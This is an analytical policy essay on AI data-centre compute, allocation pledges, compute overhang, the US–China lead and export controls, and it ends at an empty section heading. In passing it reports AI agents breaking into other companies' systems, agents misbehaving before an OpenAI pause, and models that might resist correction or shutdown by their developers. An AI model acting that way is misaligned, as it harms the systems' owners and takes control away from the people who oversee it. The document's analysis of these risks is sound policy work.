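Some of a data centre's electricity goes to cooling and converting voltage, and the rest runs the servers, which do the computing. Engineers often count a data centre's chips in units of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the processors, memory and network switches around it draw about as much again.

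Each H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. But the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a large training run might reach 40 percent of that speed.

Developers use these operations to train more capable models. With more operations, they can train a larger model, show it more text or give it more practice at solving problems. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But capability also depends on the training method. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. The owner of a data centre can therefore train better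 models each year on the same chips.

Once the chips are running, their owner decides how to divide them among four kinds of work. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Research includes running earlier experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Inference means running models for users. Safety work uses the same chips, because evaluators must run a model many thousands of times to look for dangerous behaviour.

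In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments. Published figures for a model's "training compute" usually leave out such experiments. Epoch AI found, for example, that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, though it probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall. A rule that limited only final training runs would not cover most of the work that leads to them.

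### One gigawatt, worked through

Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, at 946 megawatts, or about one gigawatt. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts across all its sites at the end of 2025.

Suppose that each H100-class chip, with its share of the server, needs 1.4 kilowatts. Then one gigawatt runs

1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 700,000 chips.

One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips perform

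700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the most of any model for which Epoch AI has published an estimate. The gigawatt could therefore power almost five such training runs in 100 days.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) supports the figure of 1.4 kilowatts, using 1,453 watts for an H100 with its server equipment, before cooling. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling, each chip needs about 1.7 kilowatts, so the site can run fewer of them. Newer chips would let the site do more computing with the same power. Nvidia's GB200 draws 2,090 watts but does the work of about two and a half H100s.

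Counting hours of chip time is another way to check the answer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. The 700,000 chips would supply 1.68 billion hours in 100 days, enough for nearly seven Grok 4s. The two methods give different answers because Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI's chips ran at 57 percent of their standard speed, rather than the 40 percent assumed here. Neither answer is precise because, as Epoch AI stresses, xAI's public statements were often vague.

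| Assumption | Operations in 100 days | Grok 4-sized runs, whole site | Grok 4-sized runs, a quarter of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, cooling power extra | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| H100s, cooling included in the gigawatt | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GB200s, cooling power extra | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| H100s, counted in chip-hours | not needed | 6.8 | 1.7 |

In every row, a company could reserve three quarters of the site for users and still match the largest published training run within about 100 days.

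However, training runs larger than Grok 4's may well have happened since. Most developers keep their training compute secret, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes. If the fivefold yearly growth continued, training a frontier model in mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and a quarter of the gigawatt would need more than a year to perform them. The restriction would therefore constrain a company with one such site but barely affect a company with five.

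### Pledges that cap a share

Mark Zuckerberg has proposed a promise of this sort, and set out his reasoning in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't give substantial compute to recursive self-improvement will fall behind. But he also argues that if a self-improving system pulls far enough ahead, it could become more powerful than everyone else combined. He therefore proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while giving the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

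Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, calls Zuckerberg's approach "less a plan to stop the race than a proposal to outbuild it". Zuckerberg's letter supports that reading. He wants data centres and power plants built faster, and warns that delaying American model releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

In September, while other executives were calling for a slower pace, Zuckerberg wrote that committing most compute to serving people is "one of the best ways to ensure we develop this technology safely", according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. *Mark Zuckerberg critica apelos para desacelerar desenvolvimento da IA* (2026) reports that he said Meta had made this commitment and other laboratories could do the same. By November, according to TheWrap, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was describing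 it as a call for all laboratories, "including our own", to give users the "vast majority" of their compute, though neither man gave a percentage.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, proposed in Townhall that Trump arrange a second accord in which each frontier developer commits at least 75 percent of its computing power to businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. The outside evaluators from the September accord would check compliance, so the government would need no new agency. Thayer says developers now spend less than 40 percent on inference, but he doesn't name the source of that estimate. It is lower than Epoch AI's figure of about half for OpenAI in 2025, though Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic spent most of its compute budget that year on research and training.

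Thayer's proposal would cost a company something. Let T be a company's total compute and s the share it reserves for users. What remains for everything else is

(1 − s) × T.

A company that moves from an even split to Thayer's 75 percent halves the compute it has left for research and training. That compute returns to its old level once the company's total compute doubles. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate it doubles every six months, so the pledge would put OpenAI's research about six months behind where it would otherwise have been. After that, research compute would grow as fast as before.

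The formula also gives companies a reason to build more. A laboratory that wants a gigawatt for research needs two gigawatts in total under an even split and four under Thayer's rule. Capping research's share is therefore compatible with the race for infrastructure, and may even speed it up.

If a developer promised a fixed cap on the total operations it used for research and training, new data centres could serve users but could not add to those operations. Better algorithms would still let the developer get more out of each operation. On Egan's figure, a fixed cap would allow twice the effective training after eight months and eight times as much after two years, so a cap meant to hold capability steady would have to fall over time.

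It is also difficult to decide what counts as serving users. AI research now consists partly of running finished models that write code and plan experiments, which is technically inference. Thayer excludes "internal self-improvement runs", but it is less clear how he would count a start-up that buys access to a model and uses it to design better ones. Safety research, by contrast, usually happens inside the company, so it would have to compete with capability research for the remaining quarter.

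The majority share of compute that was supposed to protect people would be worth very little against a much more efficient AI system. In Zuckerberg's own example, a self-improving system gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If it ran on a tenth of the world's compute while people used the rest with older methods, it would have 10 units of intelligence to their 0.9, or about 92 percent of the total.

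His partial answer is that laboratories must release what they build. If users received the improved system promptly, their nine tenths of the chips would become 100 times more productive too. The protection then comes from fast release, which a pledge on compute does not guarantee. Fast release also means distributing a system when the company understands it least.

A share cap does have the merit of ruling out a sudden sprint, in which a company takes its chips away from customers and puts all of them into self-improvement. A company that keeps to a 75 percent pledge needs four times as long for any given training run as it would using all its chips. This helps only if somebody can detect a breach while it is still happening, and under the September accord each company chooses its own evaluator.

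An earlier OpenAI promise about compute shows how much depends on the wording. In July 2023 the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received it. Even if it had, its share of OpenAI's compute would soon have fallen well below 20 percent, because the pledge covered only what the company had already secured. If "secured" meant the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, the pledge amounted to about 21,000 H100s, or roughly 1 percent of the company's fleet at the end of 2025.

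### The case that infrastructure is neutral

Most AI data centres aren't part of the frontier race, at least for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to ordinary business, such as choosing which advertisements people see. The same building can serve either purpose, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in *Winning the AI race* in May 2025.

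Smith also distinguished a race to innovate from a race to spread AI through the economy. He argued that in earlier industrial revolutions the countries that adopted a technology fastest often gained more than those that invented it. If he is right, a government could want many more data centres just to lead in using AI. Zuckerberg adds that, for defence, police, armies and network engineers need more compute than their attackers.

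Owners do not choose freely between these uses, because idle chips are expensive. Leaving 700,000 chips idle for 100 days would waste about $3.4 billion at about $2 per chip per hour, which is close to the price Epoch AI uses for renting an H100. Companies that have borrowed to build must pay interest in the meantime, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity on long contracts. A board that has promised investors rapid growth will not want to leave half a site idle for a safety test.

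A large debt could push data centre owners towards serving customers instead of training models, since customers bring in revenue. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a company that stopped training could probably sell the spare capacity. But customers prefer the best model, and Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". A company that stopped training for long would risk losing the customers who pay for its data centres, so debt gives it reasons both to serve customers and to keep training.

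Supporters of domestic construction also argue that it makes AI easier to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set in secret, but a large data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips, governments can deny access to them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Egan likewise calls compute "significantly more controllable through policy" than know-how.

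The US government can inspect a site in Texas, demand its records and order its owner to shut it down, but it can only ask for these things if the site is abroad. Egan wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, while other partners receive less powerful systems. She wants this mainly for the sake of American leadership, but the policy would also help the government enforce limits if it wanted to.

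Governments have already used compute as a trigger for regulation. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and very large clusters of chips. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's 2025 transparency law uses the same threshold to define which models it covers. The gigawatt site would reach that threshold in a little over four days.

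The government could count and regulate compute on home soil, but a politician who gives this as a reason for building also has to support inspectors and a law for them to enforce. Chip counts alone also give limited information. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. An inspector with access to company records could make a much better estimate. Outsiders also can't tell by looking at a data centre whether its chips are answering users' questions or training the next model.

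The concentration of compute that helps regulators also gives its owners power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, argues that control over compute is a tool of domination in its own right, and that Zuckerberg leaves this out when he promises superintelligence for everyone. Sastry and colleagues also warn that regulating AI through compute could concentrate power and intrude on privacy. Building more data centres may make it easier to correct one developer's system while leaving society more dependent on the few companies that own them.

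The third argument for neutrality is that a power plant can take years to plan and build, whereas a government can tighten a rule on training in months. A country that builds now can decide later how much of the capacity to use for frontier training, and if it restricts AI, the power plants can still supply homes and factories. If it doesn't build, and AI turns out to be both safe and valuable, it will need years to catch up.

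A larger stock of chips also shortens the time between dropping a limit and reaching a dangerous system. Arms-control experts use the term "breakout time" for the nuclear equivalent, which is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb after abandoning its restrictions. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁸ operations to train, about 20 times as many as Grok 4. A country with one gigawatt of data centres would need about 410 days to train it. With ten gigawatts it would need 41 days, which would leave other governments little time to notice and respond.

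The same thing happens under an allocation pledge. With a quarter of the ten gigawatts, training the dangerous system would take about 165 days, but a company that abandoned the pledge and used all ten could finish in 41.

A large stock of computing power also lets a company attempt more training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. A company will then be able to repeat the world's most ambitious training run of 2022 several times a day.

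Building therefore keeps options open if a government can keep to its limits, but makes failure more dangerous if it can't. Two politicians who agree on every number above may still disagree about construction because one trusts future governments more. Trump's remarks make it hard for him to claim that building is neutral. At the July event he presented the new power plants as a way to stay ahead of China, and said "whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period".

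### The compute overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay, Sam Altman gave a safety argument for moving quickly. He considered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, could arrive soon or late, and whether the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow step, partly because an early start would leave "less of a compute overhang".

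A compute overhang is a stock of unused computing power that would let AI capability jump quickly once someone used it. If the world's supply of AI chips doubled every year and all developers stopped training larger models for three years, they would have eight times as many chips when they started again, and the next model might be far beyond anything people had learned to control. If they had carried on, they would have made the same advance in three smaller steps and could have studied each model before building the next.

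The argument depends on the supply of chips growing regardless of what developers do. That was a reasonable assumption for a company that bought a small part of the supply, but it became much less so in February 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued within days that this undercut OpenAI's safety strategy. In January 2025, Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years.

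Critics charge that Altman justified developing AI quickly by pointing to the growing supply of chips, then set out to make that supply grow faster. The contrast is sharper because he wrote in the 2023 essay that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

His best defence is that an overhang consists of *unused* compute, and OpenAI's data centres are busy. If a company uses every new chip as it arrives, capability rises steadily and no spare compute builds up to allow a sudden jump. Also, the passage about limits concerned compute for creating new models, so he could build data centres to serve hundreds of millions of users and still accept such a limit. He could add that rivals were going to build anyway, but this is a weaker defence of the chip plan, which was meant to increase the whole world's supply.

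This defence clears Altman of logical inconsistency, but it does not show that his plans reduce the danger he described. Chips that serve users today can train a model next month if the developer controls them. Epoch AI points out that a developer may be unable to reassign the machines on which a cloud partner runs its models, but it can turn the busy chips it does control into spare compute whenever it chooses.

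A better algorithm could create an overhang even if nobody changed their plans. If somebody discovered how to get 100 times as much work from each chip, as Zuckerberg imagines, every data centre would suddenly have far more capacity than its owner needed for existing work. The more data centres had been built by then, the bigger the jump would be.

The overhang argument causes the most trouble for politicians who want to build quickly and also promise to pause training if it becomes dangerous. Each policy is reasonable on its own, but pausing during a building boom creates an overhang. If OpenAI stopped training for six months while its compute kept growing at the 2025 pace, it would resume training with twice as much.

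A government could soften the jump in AI capabilities after a pause by slowing construction while the pause lasts, or by letting developers return to full scale in stages. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would also work in stages. They could turn a large jump into several smaller ones if they were low enough and everyone with enough chips observed them.

### Who pays for power, and what federal land can buy

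Under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a prominent pledge about data centres, technology companies pay for the power infrastructure they need, so that households don't pay for it through their electricity bills. It has nothing to do with controlling AI. According to Trump, more than 220 utilities, technology companies, state governments and other partners had signed it by July 2026. He said companies would build their own power plants beside their data centres and sell surplus power to the grid.

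Whether a company keeps its promise not to raise its neighbours' bills does not show whether its models are safe. It could keep the promise while training a model that it could not switch off. Politicians who mention the pledge when asked about human control are changing the subject. The pledge may also help the race along, since it answers one of the main complaints of voters who oppose data centres.

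Biden's order of 14 January 2025, "Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", connected construction to the safety of models. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. In return for land and faster permits, the companies had to bring new clean power, protect the sites against theft and sabotage, and help evaluate what the models developed there meant for national security.

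The order linked construction to safety only narrowly. National-security testing checks for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and a model could pass while still resisting correction by its developer. The conditions applied only on federal land, so a company could avoid them by building elsewhere. But the order showed that a government can make safety work a condition of building faster.

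Trump left Biden's order in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025, before any data centre could have opened under it. His replacement, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", kept the offer of federal land and extended the help with permits, but dropped the requirement to evaluate models. The accord of September 2026 brought back outside assessment in another form. It is broader than Biden's condition because it covers the six companies' frontier models wherever they train them. But unlike a lease, the accord is not a contract that the government can enforce.

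## The argument that the leader can afford to be careful

Someone who supports both the data centres and human control of AI can argue that racing now will let the country be careful later. On this view, a country that is far ahead in AI can stop to repair a dangerous system and still be ahead afterwards, which it couldn't do if it were level with its rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of this argument in 2024 in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would scale up quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, and offer a share of AI's benefits to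 countries that joined it. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made a related case to a Senate committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, he argued that the contest will decide whether AI serves governments that restrain power or those that concentrate it.

The full argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever the United States does.
2. People are more likely to stay in control if the right country builds it first.
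3. A lead can be turned into time for safety work.
4. The leader will use its lead that way.
5. Pushing ahead lengthens the lead instead of making the rival speed up.

Aschenbrenner relies on all five. Feith defends American leadership and explains how to preserve it, but does not argue that a lead gives time for safety.

### Whether somebody will build it anyway

China is usually named as the rival, but its government may have a different goal. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI that is cheap to run, widely used, and built into factories, cars and robots, and that they are not aiming for AGI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching AGI.

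Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to change course once it sees American AI revenue grow rapidly and trillion-dollar data centres being built. He may be right, but on his account American success brings China fully into the race. American policy would then be partly causing the Chinese competition that is supposed to justify it.

The premise that others would keep building if the leader stopped is more plausible for a company than for a country. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would continue. But those companies are subject to American law, and a president or senator could help restrain all of them at once, so the fact that they would continue is a weak excuse for either official.

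### Whether it matters who is first

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. He thinks superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons. A dictator with such a lead could also replace his soldiers and police with obedient machines and never fear a coup.

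All this concerns which people end up in control, but doesn't address whether anyone can correct or stop the AI. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an American one is no safer than a Chinese one. Even a politician who fears permanent dictatorship more than losing control of AI gains nothing by winning the race with a system that nobody controls.

Some evidence suggests that American developers are more careful. Chan reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among others, found Chinese models weaker in basic safety features, such as resistance to tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. But a model that resists misuse by its customers does not necessarily accept correction from its developer. American AI agents had also broken into other companies' systems by the time of the September accord.

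In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that an American victory would protect democracy even if the AI obeyed. A system that let the United States dominate other states would give whoever ran it similar power at home, probably more than courts and elections could check. A race adds to the danger because it rewards speed and secrecy, which leave the public without a say.

Aschenbrenner trusts competition, the correction of errors and the American constitutional system. These are real advantages over a one-party state, but they protect citizens only as long as a court or a legislature can overrule the people who command the AI. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has a reason to want that check in place before the race is won.

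### How far ahead the United States is

Chan estimates that China's best models are "several months or more" behind the American frontier. This is an expert's judgement based on their performance on many tests. Other observers give similar figures for particular models. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the Chinese model Yi-Large reached GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz judged in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed many American politicians, had been four to six months behind at its closest.

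These estimates compare release dates, so they leave out models that a company has finished but not released. They also depend on the choice of tests, since a Chinese model may be close in mathematics and further behind in long tasks on a computer. They don't show a steady trend, because each observer chose a different model and judged it differently.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, measures the gap in points instead of months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index in late September 2026 with 58, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The difference of about 12 points reflects how the companies release their models as well as which country they are in. Anthropic's model is closed, so customers can use it only through Anthropic and its partners, while Xiaomi's is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on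 their own computers.

The national gap is the distance between the best American model and the best Chinese model, whether open or closed. The gap between open and closed models is the distance between the best open model and the best closed model from any country. People easily confuse the two because Chinese companies release many of their top models openly and American companies mostly don't. If a Chinese company had a better closed model than Xiaomi's open one, the national gap would be smaller than 12 points.

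The gap in chips is much larger. Feith cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects the United States to produce the equivalent of about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000. Chan reports that Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its newest chips this year. If each is an eighth to a fifth as powerful as Nvidia's best, together they equal about 94,000 to 150,000 B300s, which is within the institute's range.

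American production is therefore at least 40 times Huawei's, yet China is only months behind in models. Chan attributes this to more efficient methods, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. So Huawei's chips are only part of what Chinese companies have used to build their models. If China runs out of ways to compensate for the chip gap, that gap may be a better guide to the future than the current gap in models.

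China is ahead on at least one measure of use. According to Chan, its models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The claim that the United States is "winning" can therefore be true of frontier models and chips but not of downloads.

### What a lead can buy

A lead buys at most its own length in delay. If the leader is L months ahead, stops for D months, and its rival keeps going at the same pace, the lead that remains is

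L − D.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might need to delay by six months in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He also contrasts a two-month lead with a two-year lead. The table adds an eight-month lead as one possible reading of "several months or more".

| Lead at the start | After a 6-month delay | After a 12-month delay | After a 24-month delay |
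|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 10 months behind | 22 months behind |
| 8 months | 2 months ahead | 4 months behind | 16 months behind |
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 12 months ahead | Level |

In September 2026 Amodei asked for an "extra year or two". An eight-month lead is too short for that. The United States would have to be much further ahead than Chan thinks it is, or China would have to slow down as well.

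Going slowly instead of stopping doesn't get around this limit. A leader that works at half speed takes 16 months to lose an eight-month lead, but it has still given up only eight months of progress. Aschenbrenner's other suggestion, to move a large share of computing power from building better models to safety research, would set the leader back about as much as a delay would. If a company growing as fast as OpenAI gave half its research chips to safety, its other research would fall about six months behind, by the same arithmetic as for Thayer's 75 percent pledge.

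The leader can't use its whole lead to be careful, because it will probably want to keep some margin. If it insists on finishing three months ahead, an eight-month lead leaves five months for caution. Theft could also wipe out the lead. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal a finished model.

A rival that catches up with the leader might not overtake it. If the rival mostly copies, it would have nothing left to copy once it drew level, and might then slow down. Chan's account suggests that China would not stall completely, because its laboratories also publish original work that American researchers respect.

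Nobody knows whether a lead would give researchers enough time to make a superintelligence controllable. Aschenbrenner's plan makes sense if a few well-chosen months would be enough, but if the problem needs ten years, a two-year lead only delays the same risk. Researchers learn most from studying the dangerous systems themselves, so a leader should save its lead until those systems exist, but by then it will be under the most pressure to keep going.

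Katzke and Futerman argue that being first gives a country a decisive military advantage only if AI's abilities jump very quickly, because with gradual progress other countries could build their own systems and keep up. But in theory, developers are also most likely to lose control during a very quick jump. The leader would have hardly any time to be careful in that case, while slower progress would allow more time but make leading less valuable.

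Aschenbrenner's argument avoids this problem if the United States has a long enough lead to delay and still be ahead. A two-year lead would be enough, but an eight-month lead would shrink to two months after the six-month delay he suggests, and he calls a two-month lead "no margin at all for safety".

### Whether the leader would spend it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models, is a good test of whether a leader would slow down. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

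Under the new version, a pause is due only if the safeguards fall short and Anthropic is well ahead. The company has thus made its lead a condition for caution, much as Aschenbrenner did with the country's lead.

Semafor described the purpose of the change as avoiding a slowdown in development. The change is easiest to defend if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. The publication Transformer titled its critical account "The end of voluntary pauses". A company level with its competitors can now continue with inadequate safeguards without violating its own policy. It also has a reason to underestimate its lead, because a smaller lead means fewer duties.

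The policy also shows that a country's lead differs from a company's lead. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are level with one another and eight months ahead of China. The United States then has an eight-month lead, but no company has a lead over the other two. Each would pause only if it were well ahead of the others, so none would pause, however far behind China was.

A single national project would solve this, because it would have no domestic competitor. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, as Katzke and Futerman report. The government could also order the American companies to slow down together. But the White House Accord leaves the companies in competition and sets no common pace.

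Companies sometimes stop without being safely ahead, as OpenAI did in September 2026. That example gives the fourth premise some support, but only for a short pause by a company that had already seen its own agents misbehave.

Political leaders have their own reasons to hold on to a lead. They can't be sure how long it is, because a rival may have a secret project, so the safest assumption for a defence minister is that the rival is close. If Zuckerberg is right that even a month's delay could endanger the lead, it leaves no time for safety work.

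Anyone who relies on this argument should be able to say how long a lead is enough, what discovery would trigger a delay, and who would order the delay. Bratman's requirement of means-end coherence applies here, because a plan to use the lead for a delay later requires some steps now. Bessent's aim of staying ahead is compatible with such a plan, but Trump's promise never to stifle AI, taken literally, rules it out.

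### Whether pushing ahead widens the lead

A rival can respond to American progress by speeding up, copying it or attacking it, and each response weakens the argument in a different way.

Chan gives the example that when the United States restricted sales of chips and chipmaking machines, Chinese leaders made self-sufficiency in chips a priority across the whole industry. A visible American sprint towards superintelligence might similarly speed up Chinese AI research. Aschenbrenner would reply that China will make an all-out effort in any case, so the United States loses nothing by starting early. The two sides disagree about the factual question of whether China's present focus on cheap and practical AI would last if America slowed down.

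Copying makes speed less useful. Suppose a Chinese company always needs seven months to reproduce a new American model. If American companies double their pace, the Chinese company is still seven months behind, so the leader has no more time for safety than before, and the world reaches dangerous systems sooner. To lengthen the lead, American companies would have to make copying harder by guarding their models and detecting distillation.

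The lead itself creates the danger of attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, China and Russia would see an American project close to success as a threat to their existence. They might strike data centres or chip factories first, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. A rival would have less reason to attack if it still expected to win, but it would expect that only in a close race. The United States would face a trade-off, because the long lead that gives it time for safety would also give its rivals a motive for war.

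Aschenbrenner sees this danger and proposes a bargain. He argues that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules. A Chinese government that knew it had lost might well prefer this to war. But China would have to trust a promise that the United States would soon be able to break, and it might act before the offer came.

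Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence brings decisive military power, and the danger of attack depends on that assumption. They also note that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A politician who wants only that advantage gives China much less reason to attack, but also has less reason to claim that everything depends on being first.

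### Slowing the rival through chip export controls

A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival with export controls on chips. This approach is the easiest to combine with caution at home, because it does not require the country's own companies to go any faster.

Feith calls computing power China's main chokepoint. He wants the United States to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access to American chips through rented computers abroad. He thinks this is consistent with light regulation at home, because a free economy has never been obliged to sell its most sensitive technology to an adversary.

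By his account, the Trump administration's policy has been much looser than its language. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them in July. In December it also approved the more powerful H200, although China had received none by April 2026. For months, Chinese companies could apparently buy even Nvidia's top Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, until the Commerce Department announced on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. Mowshowitz has accused the government of giving away the country's main advantage for temporary market share. Approving these sales conflicts in practice with calling it imperative to win the race, regardless of any pledge to keep AI under human control.

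The scale of smuggling gives a rough idea of how much time export controls can gain. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the middle figure is right, China had about 2 million in total, which is close to what OpenAI alone had, according to Epoch AI's figures.

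Suppose that perfect enforcement had removed that third. If a rival's computing power doubles every d months, and controls cut it to a fraction f of what it would have been, the rival falls behind by

d × log₂(1/f) months.

With f = 2/3 and computing power that doubles every year, the delay is seven months. But better methods also help the rival. If every eight months they halve the computing power it needs, the rate Egan reports, its effective computing power doubles about every five months and the delay shrinks to just under three months. Under the same assumptions, controls would have to remove nine tenths of China's computing power to delay it by 16 months, which falls within Amodei's "extra year or two".

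The main objection is that controls push China to replace American chips with its own. Chan reports that domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's market in 2025, while Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more before 2023. He concludes that controls slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry later. Feith replies that China would have pursued its own chips anyway, since it also built up its solar panel, battery and high-speed rail industries, which the United States never restricted in a comparable way. He adds that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia.

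Both could be right, because a company can win customers in a protected market while its products fall behind the world's best. How much the disagreement matters depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it is three years away, a delay now matters much more than a stronger Chinese chip industry in ten years. If it is 20 years away, the controls may by then have helped create a rival that no longer depends on anything the United States can withhold.

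Controls could also have uses beyond the race. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Feith supports, would require makers of advanced chips to build in ways of detecting when somebody diverts them. Governments that could locate chips to stop smuggling could also more easily check whether anyone was breaking a limit on training.

### Safety work as a way of winning

Mowshowitz thinks safety and speed are partly a false choice. He argues that increasing work on alignment and security somewhat from today's level would not slow American AI down and would help the country win the race. His reasons are that people use AI more when they can trust it, good security keeps a rival from stealing it, and developers can keep advancing only if their systems remain manageable.

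The point about security is the strongest. A laboratory that guards its models against theft protects the country's lead and also keeps dangerous systems away from people who would remove their safeguards. Aschenbrenner wants better security for both reasons, since he fears theft by North Korea and Iran as well as China. But a laboratory that locks everything down may also shut out independent researchers who could find its mistakes.

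The evidence on trust is mixed. Chinese models have weaker safety features, yet developers around the world choose them because they are good and cost little or nothing. Chan mentions that even Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But American companies earn far more from their models, and a bank or a hospital may care more about reliability than a start-up does. Customers also notice only some faults. They will complain if a model deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether it would resist being shut down.

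Mowshowitz's claim covers only moderate increases in safety effort. If a company spends very little on safety, the next million dollars may well pay for itself in fewer accidents and more customers. But stopping the best model for six months helps competitors, however much the company learns. Winning isn't Mowshowitz's only concern, and he would put humanity's survival and control ahead of beating China. A politician who puts winning first can accept his argument for inexpensive safety work, but would still need a lead, and the willingness to give it up, to support a long delay.

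## The argument that rivals can compete and still agree on limits

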